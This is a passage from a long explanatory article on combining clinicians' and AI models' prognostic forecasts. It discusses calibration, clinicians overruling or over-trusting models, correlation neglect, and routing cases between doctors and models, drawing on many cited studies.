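In a 2025 benchmark, *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models*, 35 physicians used written summaries of 404 cases to forecast whether each patient would visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days. The correlation between confidence and performance was 0.07 for the physicians, which chance could explain, and 0.21 for a machine-learning model trained on hospital records.

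A correlation of 0.21 between certainty and accuracy is enough to be useful, though both figures look small. The clinician in the worked example, who was right 80% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, has a correlation of 0.22. With a correlation of 0.07, the clinician would be right about 73% of the time when sure and 67% when unsure. Following that clinician when sure and the model otherwise would give 72.6% accuracy, barely better than the model's 72%.

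In the benchmark, the physicians were also further behind the model, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.79, so there was even less reason to let their certainty override it. However, they read summaries written by GPT-5 instead of seeing the patients, and a doctor's best reason for being sure may be something they noticed at the bedside.

The most encouraging evidence comes from patients close to death. In PiPS2, doctors were usually right when they expected a patient to die within a week, but they missed most of the deaths. Nurses had similar results, with 79% of these predictions correct, but they predicted only 35% of the deaths. Stone and colleagues published counts that show what the doctors predicted for the patients they missed.

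| Doctor's forecast of survival | Patients | Died within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | 122 | 77% |
| 1–2 weeks | 114 | 43% |
| 2–4 weeks | 234 | 21% |
| 4–8 weeks | 414 | 7% |
| Over 8 weeks | 925 | 2% |
| None given | 24 | 38% |

Doctors were reliable at both ends of the scale. Of the 157 deaths they failed to predict, 97 were among patients they had expected to live one to four weeks. In those cases, the doctors had expected death fairly soon but misjudged the date, and they weren't confident that the patient would survive the week.

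It therefore seems safe to follow the doctor when they expect death within a week. But if the model expects death within a week and the doctor doesn't, the doctor's forecast is a poor reason to override the model. A second forecast could help most for patients given one to four weeks. It is still unclear whether doctors beat the model when they predict imminent death, because Stone and colleagues did not report how the PiPS models did in each row of this table. Those deaths may be easy for both doctors and models to predict, as in the bottom row of the worked example.

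### When the model's certainty is informative

A model's certainty can set the weights too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much this matters with 110 volunteers, who judged which of four dot colours was most common in a short animation. The volunteers answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and then answered again. The experiment tested assisted judgement, but it shows how much information the AI's confidence can carry.

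Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Another AUROC measures this separation, comparing right answers with wrong ones instead of patients who died with patients who survived. A fifth AI was less accurate, but its confidence was excellent at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Volunteers alone | Volunteers with the AI |
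|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time was as helpful as the best of the others, because volunteers could tell from its stated confidence when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers call this property metacognitive sensitivity, which differs from calibration. An AI that gives 66% confidence to every answer and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone decide which answers to believe. Developers can fix poor calibration by relabelling the confidence levels, but fixing poor sensitivity usually requires a different model.

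The larger gains in this experiment could not occur with a forecast of death or survival. When an AI's answer of "red" is probably wrong, any of three other colours could be right, but when a model's forecast of survival is probably wrong, changing it to death would make the model more accurate. For a two-outcome forecast that is right 66% of the time, the AUROC of its confidence cannot exceed about 0.74 unless some of its answers are wrong more often than right, in which case reversing them would raise its accuracy. Only the first two rows of the table are close to that range, and the volunteers' accuracy rose by two points from the first to the second.

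The volunteers also learned the correct answer after each of 100 animations, so they could find out how reliable the AI's confidence was. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right, or may never learn.

### What each method needs

Different ways of combining forecasts require different kinds of calibration. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse these requirements in terms of the groups of patients for which a forecaster is calibrated. A model that gave every PiPS2 patient a 14% risk of dying within a week would be calibrated for the whole group, but not for patients who were already unconscious. A better model is calibrated for smaller, more specific groups.

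A fitted rule that combines the model's probability with a human's yes-or-no answer can at best keep the model's calibration. It loses the human's, because a yes or no hides distinctions the human has made. In PiPS2, doctors asked only whether a patient would die within a week would have answered "no" both for patients they gave one to two weeks and for those they gave more than eight weeks. Within a week, 43% of the first group and 2% of the second had died. A hospital that wants to use its clinicians' certainty should therefore ask them for percentages.

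The next method uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probability according to how often the clinician has said "will die" about patients who died and about patients who survived. Conveniently, the clinician's error rates can come from different patients than the model's data. But the method assumes that, among patients with the same outcome, the clinician's answers are unrelated to the model's. If both rely on the same blood test, the method counts that test twice and produces an overconfident probability. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it can even make a perfect model's forecasts worse, since a forecast that already reflects all the available information should not change when a clinician repeats some of it.

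They found the same problem in the blurred photographs, where the best-calibrated version of a network never produced the best combination. But in a test with skin-lesion images and simulated humans, improving the network's calibration improved the combination when the "human" knew only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, none of which the network could see. Clinicians and prognostic models share much of their information, so a regression fitted to both forecasts for the same patients is safer, because it can reduce the weights to allow for the overlap.

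Routing requires a rule that picks the better forecaster for each patient. The rule cannot do this perfectly when the clinician's advantage comes from facts that are not among its inputs.

For assisted judgement, Nalisnick and colleagues point to a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez to calibrate the model separately at each level of the human's confidence. Suppose that in the bottom row of the worked example, the model's stated confidence is 72% for every patient. The model is calibrated overall, and a clinician who is 80% sure would prefer their own forecast. But the model is right for 82% of the patients about whom the clinician is sure. Separate calibration would raise its stated confidence to 82% for those patients, and the clinician would know to follow it.

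### How far to trust a language model's certainty

A language model will give a probability or a confidence level for any patient if asked. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues), published in July 2026, researchers in Taiwan asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. They gave the same 18 facts about each patient to a machine-learning model they had trained on similar patients. ChatGPT ranked the patients by risk moderately well, and the trained model ranked them better.

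ChatGPT's percentages were much too high. For each set of forecasts, Kuo and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated the patients who died from those who survived. With well-calibrated forecasts, that cut-off should be close to the death rate, which was 20%. The cut-off was 16% for the trained model and between 74% and 88% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt's wording. A hospital that put ChatGPT's percentages straight into a log-odds average would therefore have greatly overestimated most patients' risk.

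Recalibration could correct much of this, but only for a fixed prompt and a fixed model. Kuo and colleagues used the public website, which did not show exactly which version of the model had answered. If the company updates the model, the correction may stop working without anyone at the hospital noticing.

Recalibration cannot help if a language model is equally confident about its right and wrong answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images, but on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, their confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a similar observation by Maximin Lange of King's College London, whose team saw language models give the same confidence score to textbook cases as to patients unlike any in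 their training, for whom a doctor most needs a warning.

It may be better to infer a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns than to ask for it. Yáñez and colleagues measured how much more probability Llama 2 assigned to one version of the results than to the other, and this difference tracked the model's accuracy. However, not every company gives users access to these probabilities.

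These studies used small models or GPT-5.3 Instant, and stronger models may judge their own forecasts better. For now, a hospital should give a language model's stated certainty no weight until it has tested that certainty on its own patients and found it informative.

### From certainty to weights

The same applies to a doctor's certainty. A hospital that wants to use it could proceed as follows:

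1. Ask the clinician for a percentage risk and, separately, whether they are sure or unsure of it. Do this before they see the model's forecast. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to drift towards each other over repeated decisions, and a clinician's certainty might drift towards the model's in the same way.
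2. Once the outcomes are known, calculate the clinician's and the model's Brier scores separately for the "sure" and "unsure" patients.
3. Recalibrate both forecasters within each group. If 75% of patients die when a sure doctor says 90%, for example, halving the log-odds corrects the forecast.
4. Fit the weights within each group, then test the result on new patients against a rule that ignores certainty.

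One regression can do the third step and fit the weights at the same time. If C and M are the clinician's and the model's log-odds, and s is 1 when the clinician is sure and 0 otherwise, the rule is

log-odds of pool = a + b × C + c × M + s × (a′ + b′ × C + c′ × M)

The clinician's weight is b when the clinician is unsure and b + b′ when the clinician is sure. The model's weight must also be free to change, by c′, because the model may also do better on the patients the clinician is sure about. If b′ and c′ are close to zero, certainty adds little, and the hospital can go back to the simpler rule.

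This takes a lot of data. In the top row of the worked example, if the two forecasters' errors are unrelated, they disagree about 37 of every 100 patients on whom the clinician is sure. The clinician is right about 22 of those and the model about 14. A hospital would need about 450 patients on whom the clinician is sure, or 900 patients in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. With eight oncologists and 200 patients, as in Kim's study, a hospital would do better to use one set of weights for everyone.

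## Why clinicians who see the model's forecast often fall short of the better forecaster

In practice, clinicians usually see the model's forecast before they give their own. On average, people who see an AI's answer do better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, is better alone. This is surprising because clinicians can still overrule the model when they know a decisive fact about a patient that it leaves out, so showing them the forecast ought to work at least as well as pooling.

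### Two meta-analyses

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means 2.3 points less accurate.

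In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, of only generative AI, such as language models. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of the work.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
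| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two estimates agree well, considering how much AI changed between them. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that the shortfall has grown, because the intervals overlap and the later estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

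In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

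The gain of 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI doesn't seem to have recurred in the 2026 results on generative AI. In those results, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When people are stronger, a combination has to beat them to beat both.

### From hotel reviews to survival

Few of these experiments concerned a patient's survival. The 2026 meta-analysis excluded simple predictive models, shallow classifiers and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover SORT, NEWS, PiPS-B and most other models that hospitals use for prognosis. But a forecast of death or survival resembles the "decision" tasks in the 2024 data, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. The average effect for those tasks was −0.27, compared with a non-significant 0.19 for tasks such as writing or drawing.

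The results also varied greatly. In the 2024 data, about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so a hospital can predict very little about its own doctors and model from the average of −0.23. Whether the doctors or the model forecast more accurately may be a better guide. In the intensive care studies, staff often ranked patients at least as well as the model did, whereas oncologists usually did worse than the model. If the 2024 pattern holds for prognosis, doctors who see a model's forecast are more likely to outperform both the model and unaided doctors in intensive care than in a cancer clinic.

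The comparison also slightly overstates the shortfall. Researchers pick the better of the human and the AI after seeing both scores, which favours whichever was lucky. If the two are equally good and each mean score comes from 50 independent measurements, the higher mean will exceed the true value by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That is a noticeable part of the −0.23 difference. It cannot explain the −0.54 difference where the AI was ahead, because the bias shrinks when one of the two is clearly better.

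Nearly all of the 2024 experiments tested assisted judgement, so they are not evidence against averaging forecasts that a clinician and a model made separately.

Studies closer to prognosis have mostly tested only whether clinicians improve with a model's help. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Taylor and colleagues on a triage tool. Nurses who used it identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. These results don't show whether the nurses with the tool did better than the tool alone.

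### Following wrong advice

The most obvious danger is that a wrong model leads a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

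Each participant assessed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the AI's predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of the participants also saw an image explaining each prediction.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
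| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. At those rates, a hospital would lose accuracy overall if its model gave biased predictions for more than about 20% of patients, or about 33% if the predictions came with explanations. Real models are seldom biased on purpose, but a hospital can easily end up with one that is inaccurate for a particular group of patients, as SORT v2 was for those having vascular surgery.

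The explanations should have helped the participants notice the problem, but they reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which chance could explain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, includes a study with a similarly disappointing result. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant.

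The meta-analyses differ on whether AI explanations help. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's output came with an explanation, but they tested many other factors too and didn't correct for the number of tests.

Wrong advice may be harder to catch in prognosis than in diagnosis. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of an X-ray can look at the X-ray again, but has no comparable way to check a predicted 40% risk of death and will not find out for days or months whether the patient survives.

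### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians can also ignore a model that is right. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's, which shows how often each mistake occurs. The last two columns of the table come from their published counts. "Gave in to wrong advice" is how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. "Rejected right advice" is how often they stayed wrong when the AI was right.

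| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Gave in to wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 84% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 59% |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 63% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 66% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 23% |
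| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 19% |

The combination failed to beat both only in the studies in the top four rows, which are also the only four in which the AI was stronger. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern the dominance trap. They argue that clinicians come to rely on a very good AI and stop correcting its mistakes, which is the one thing they could contribute to the combination.

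Their own counts point to a different explanation. In the four failures, clinicians accepted wrong advice at most 15% of the time but rejected correct advice 59% to 84% of the time. They often overruled the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did. In the bowel-bleeding study, they kept their own answer in 1,059 of 1,510 disagreements and were right in only 410 of those 1,059.

That study and the one on ulcerative colitis were parts of the same project, which recruited 274 medical professionals across Europe. Clinicians rejected right advice about equally often in both studies, at 63% and 66%, and followed wrong advice more often in the colitis study. Yet the combination fell five points short of the AI on bleeding, while on colitis it beat both the AI and the clinicians alone. The main difference is that the AI was right in 68% of the disagreements about bleeding but only 45%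 of those about colitis, so sticking to their own answers hurt clinicians' accuracy more on bleeding.

Clinicians may start to fall short of the better forecaster without changing their behaviour. If a hospital replaces a mediocre model with an excellent one and its doctors overrule it as often as before, the overruling that used to improve their forecasts will start to harm them. Training doctors to be more sceptical of the model would make this worse.

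Some caution is needed because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and clinicians might trust a familiar product more. The counts also include many answers from the same people, with seven orthopaedists producing all of the spinal results.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can trust a model about the right amount in general and still combine its forecasts badly with their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. The main analysis covered two of these, abnormal shadowing in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

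Agarwal and colleagues had the radiologists read X-rays alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's history and test results, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The radiologists knew this. They had read how the AI was built and how well it performed, studied 50 example patients with its output, and passed a comprehension test.

There is no definitive test for most of these abnormalities, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. Some participants read each patient's case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the case. Others first gave a full set of answers without the AI.

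The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answers. Seeing the patient's history reduced their errors by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues then used a logistic regression to combine the AI's probabilities with those the radiologists had given without the AI. The combination's AUROC was 0.88, higher than the AI's 0.85. The X-rays and the AI were the same as before, so the information needed to beat the AI was available, but on average the radiologists couldn't extract it as the simple formula did.

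Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's forecast helped when it put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist was already confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their opinions:

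log-odds given with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI less weight than their own opinion: d was close to 1, but b was lower. They also treated the AI's evidence as if it were entirely separate from their own, although both came from the same image. Economists call this second mistake *correlation neglect*.

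In the earlier example of two 80% forecasts, the right combined forecast was 94% because the doctor and the model had separate evidence. If both had relied on the same blood test, the right combined forecast would have been 80%. A doctor who always assumes separate evidence but gives the model half weight will say 89% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. No general advice to trust the model more or less would correct both errors.

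Correlation neglect can also explain why a forecast in the middle of the range does harm. Suppose 10% of patients on a ward die. A model gives one patient a 40% risk because of a high lactate level, which often means that tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor has seen the same result but puts the risk at 5%, knowing that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which temporarily raises lactate. Compared with the usual 10%, the model's 40% multiplies the odds of death by six, though it may look uninformative because it is close to 50%. If the doctor counts it as new evidence, 5% becomes 24%. The doctor should have stayed close to 5%, because that estimate already accounted correctly for the lactate.

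#### When more information makes forecasts worse

Seeing another forecast never hurts a perfect reasoner, who can ignore it if it adds nothing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this stops being true for someone with correlation neglect. They split the effect of showing the AI's answer into the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge and a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger, the person would be better off not seeing the AI's answer.

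Which part wins depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. Amin and colleagues treat both as drawing clues from a common pool, and a simple case with invented numbers shows what happens. A doctor forms an opinion by averaging 10 equally reliable clues, and a model averages some clues of its own, several of which the doctor also has. The doctor then combines the two averages, weighting each by the number of clues behind it. That would be exactly right if they shared none. If each clue has an error variance of 1, the result has an error variance of

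(n + m + 2s) / (n + m)²

where n is the number of clues the doctor has, m is the number the model has, and s is the number they share. The table gives the error variances on a scale where the doctor alone scores 100. Lower is better.

| Model's clues | Shared with the doctor | Model alone | Doctor who sees the model | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 250 | 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 3 | 250 | 102 | 91 |
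| 8 | 6 | 125 | 93 | 83 |
| 14 | 9 | 71 | 73 | 67 |
| 8 | 8 | 125 | 105 | 100 |

When the doctor and the model share no clues, seeing even a weak model's forecast helps the doctor a lot. When the doctor has three of the model's four clues, seeing that forecast makes the doctor's own slightly worse. With the same overlap, a better model helps, and the doctor who sees its forecast beats both the model and the unaided doctor. If the model is better still, the doctor who sees its forecast does worse than the model alone, despite having a clue the model lacks. If the doctor has every clue the model has, seeing its forecast can only make the doctor's worse.

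Amin and colleagues prove that the same sequence occurs more generally. With low overlap, showing people the AI's answer helps at first, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone. With moderate overlap, showing a weak AI's answer does harm, showing a better AI's answer helps, and a very good AI again does better alone. With high overlap, showing the answer never helps. They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. All of this assumes that people never learn to combine the answers better.

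Doctors' and models' prognoses probably overlap substantially, since they draw on much of the same data. A model trained only on the first day's laboratory values might therefore add little to what an intensive care doctor already knows from looking at those values all day, even if the model is fairly accurate on its own. The same model could be more useful to a doctor who is about to take over the ward and hasn't read the notes yet.

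### When nobody looks

Software also can't improve a doctor's judgement if the doctor never opens it, and laboratory experiments rarely give doctors that choice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the system and a parallel unit didn't. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate.

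Doctors' use of the model's forecast fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it for a patient at the start of a shift would have a 17% chance six hours later. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

Yesil attributes the decline over each shift to fatigue. That is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also be finishing with patients they had already looked up, or the department may be busier at those hours. The decline over the four weeks looks more like a novelty wearing off. Doctors did keep using the system where they found it worth the trouble. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

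SHAKED does not forecast survival, but the same thing could happen at a hospital that displays a risk of death on a separate screen. An analysis of all patients would then show little benefit, however good the forecasts were. Pooling would not fully solve the problem, because tired doctors may also stop entering their own forecasts. The clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering answered only 31% of the emails asking for their forecasts.

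### Combining judgements that were made separately

When a formula combines the answers, neither clinicians nor models can be misled by the other's answer, and the results look much better. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors practise on each other's cases. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible ones. The researchers asked each of five language models for its top five diagnoses on the same cases. The doctors and models did not see each other's answers.

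The rule for combining the lists gives a diagnosis one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the doctor or model that made the list. Suppose a doctor puts a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, and a model puts pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1.5 and the clot scores 1.33, so pneumonia ranks first. The weights came from performance on a separate fifth of the cases. All doctors shared one weight, so the rule could be applied without knowing which doctors were good.

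Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and the five combined did better than 85% of doctors. Adding a single doctor to the combined models still made them more accurate. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Most of the intensive care studies lacked this last comparison.

Doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30–38% of the time, and usually put it first. When a doctor left it off, the models included it 32–51% of the time.

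That result was for diagnosis, and the same method would probably gain less in prognosis. A patient may have any of hundreds of diseases, so two forecasters who are both wrong will often name different ones, and agreement is a strong sign that both are right. A forecast of death or survival has only two possible answers, so any two forecasters who are wrong about a patient will agree. Doctors and models also both miss deaths that nothing in the patient's condition pointed to, whereas a written case with a known diagnosis at least contains clues to it.

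The study also used old models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the best available when it began, but today's models would miss fewer of these diagnoses. It is unclear whether doctors would still catch a third of the ones those models missed.

### What has helped

Combinations have done better when people and AI did different parts of a task. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results compared with the stronger party (p = 0.031). The evidence from 2024 points in the same direction but is very limited, because only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Those three averaged a g of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Neither result shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, since AI may help anyway on tasks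 that are easy to divide.

One way to divide a single forecast between clinician and model is for the clinician to judge what only a person at the bedside can, such as frailty or how the patient looks, and for a formula to turn all the inputs into a probability. The Dutch ward study did this with nine indicators of nurses' worry, and SORT does it with the ASA grade. Fitting the formula's weights to data avoids double-counting, but the method can still fail if the weights are bad, as the Palliative Prognostic Score showed. Another way is for the AI to present evidence and leave the forecast to the doctor.

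Asking clinicians to commit to a forecast first is often recommended because they can't anchor on a number they haven't seen. This has not been enough to make assisted judgement beat both the clinician and the AI. In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians committed to an answer first, and four of the seven combinations did worse than the AI alone. Committing first may even encourage clinicians to defend their first answer, which would fit how often they rejected correct advice. Settling this would take a trial that randomly assigned clinicians to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer.

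Clinicians' own forecasts are still worth recording before they see the model's. A hospital that keeps both the first and final forecasts can check whether its doctors improve on the model when they overrule it, and whether combining their first forecasts with the model's would have been more accurate than their final ones.

Training clinicians on a model's weaknesses is the most appealing remedy but also the hardest to assess. Its potential benefit is large. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should currently go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, but they calculate that if radiologists combined the AI's forecasts with their own correctly, it would be best to show the AI's forecasts to many more of them. However, the radiologists in their study double-counted even though they had already received more preparation than most hospitals provide, including the 50 examples,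 and knew exactly what the AI had and hadn't seen. Offering some of them a chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference.

The results from the volunteers who judged coloured dots suggest that feedback might work better than instruction. Doctors get too little feedback from their own patients, but a hospital could use old records to provide more. A doctor would read a past patient's notes, make a forecast, see the model's forecast, revise their own, and immediately learn the outcome. The cases could include many patients for whom the model was badly wrong, such as the amputation patients whose risk SORT underestimated.

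Such a course should also include patients on whom the model was right and most doctors were wrong. In the four cases from the seven studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A course that covered only the model's mistakes would teach them to reject more advice. When a model is better than the doctors using it, the most valuable thing for them to learn may be how rarely overriding it improves the forecast, and what the exceptions have in common.

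## Sending each case to the clinician or to the model

Routing assigns each patient's forecast to either the model or a clinician. Because the clinician never sees the model's forecast, they can't count the same evidence twice or reject good advice. In the simplest version, the model forecasts first, and its forecast is final if its confidence is above a threshold the hospital chooses. Otherwise, a clinician makes the forecast. Routing also saves time, because it needs a clinician's forecast for only some patients, while pooling needs one for every patient.

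### When routing helps

The formula for following a clinician only when they are sure applies to any rule for dividing cases between clinicians and the model. Compared with using the model for every case, accuracy changes by the share of cases sent to clinicians, multiplied by the clinicians' accuracy minus the model's on those cases. Clinicians who are less accurate than the model overall can therefore still improve the result, but only if they are more accurate on the cases they receive.

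A confidence threshold only roughly identifies the cases where people do better than the model. Researchers call the search for better rules *learning to defer*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best rule sends a case to a person when the model's expected error is greater than the person's expected error plus the cost of asking, so the cases it sends aren't necessarily the ones the model is least sure about.

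Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one group of patients a 50% risk of death and another a 20% risk. Its expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16, so it is less certain about the first group. A doctor who examines the first group can only split it into halves with risks of 45% and 55%, which lowers the score to 0.2475. In the second group, the doctor can tell patients with a 5% risk from those with a 35% risk, which lowers the score to 0.1375. Examining a patient in the second group therefore lowers the expected score nine times as much as examining one in the first, even though the model is more certain about the second group.

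For yes-or-no answers, Nalisnick and colleagues say the best rule is to defer to the human whenever the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model makes perfect use of the recorded data, the human's chance can be higher only when the human knows something that isn't in those data.

Routing wastes information, since it ignores one of the two forecasts for each case. In the earlier example of a clinician whose forecasts were better than the model's only when the clinician was sure, the best weights reduced the typical error to 8.9 points. Using the clinician's forecast when the clinician was sure and the model's otherwise gave an error of 9.1 points, which is nearly as good, and the hospital doesn't have to fit any weights.

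### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in reply to users were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common answer became its verdict, and the share of answers that matched the verdict became its confidence. Online workers checked the same sentences without help, and the researchers took a majority vote of five or six workers per sentence.

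The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right and the workers got 80.6%. The researchers then used the workers' answers for the 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The workers got 71.3% of those right and the AI got 60.5%, so the substitution raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it made mistakes. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in those 280 sentences. The workers were also less accurate on those sentences than on average, but by only 9 points, compared with 27 for the AI.

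Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which biases the result upward. The bias is probably small, because the combination also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds. A hospital would also usually have one clinician per patient rather than a vote of five or six. In a later round, individual workers were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences, so relying on one worker per sentence would still have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points.

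#### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then showed the workers parts of the AI's output to help them with the sentences it had passed on. This was risky because the AI was less accurate than the workers on those sentences. Separate groups saw different parts of the output, such as the AI's search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning or its verdict.

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, at up to 86%, but they did significantly worse than workers without help when it was wrong. The only kind of help that improved accuracy overall was showing the search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, with no sign of harm on sentences it had judged incorrectly (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it).

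When Jain and colleagues collected enough of these answers for a majority vote, routing with evidence reached 91.3%. But workers from earlier rounds could take part again, and they had been getting better at the task. In the final round, routing to practised workers *without* any help reached 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. Practice may explain half or more of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. By that round the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and workers who saw the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those who saw nothing.

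### A broader test with almost no gain

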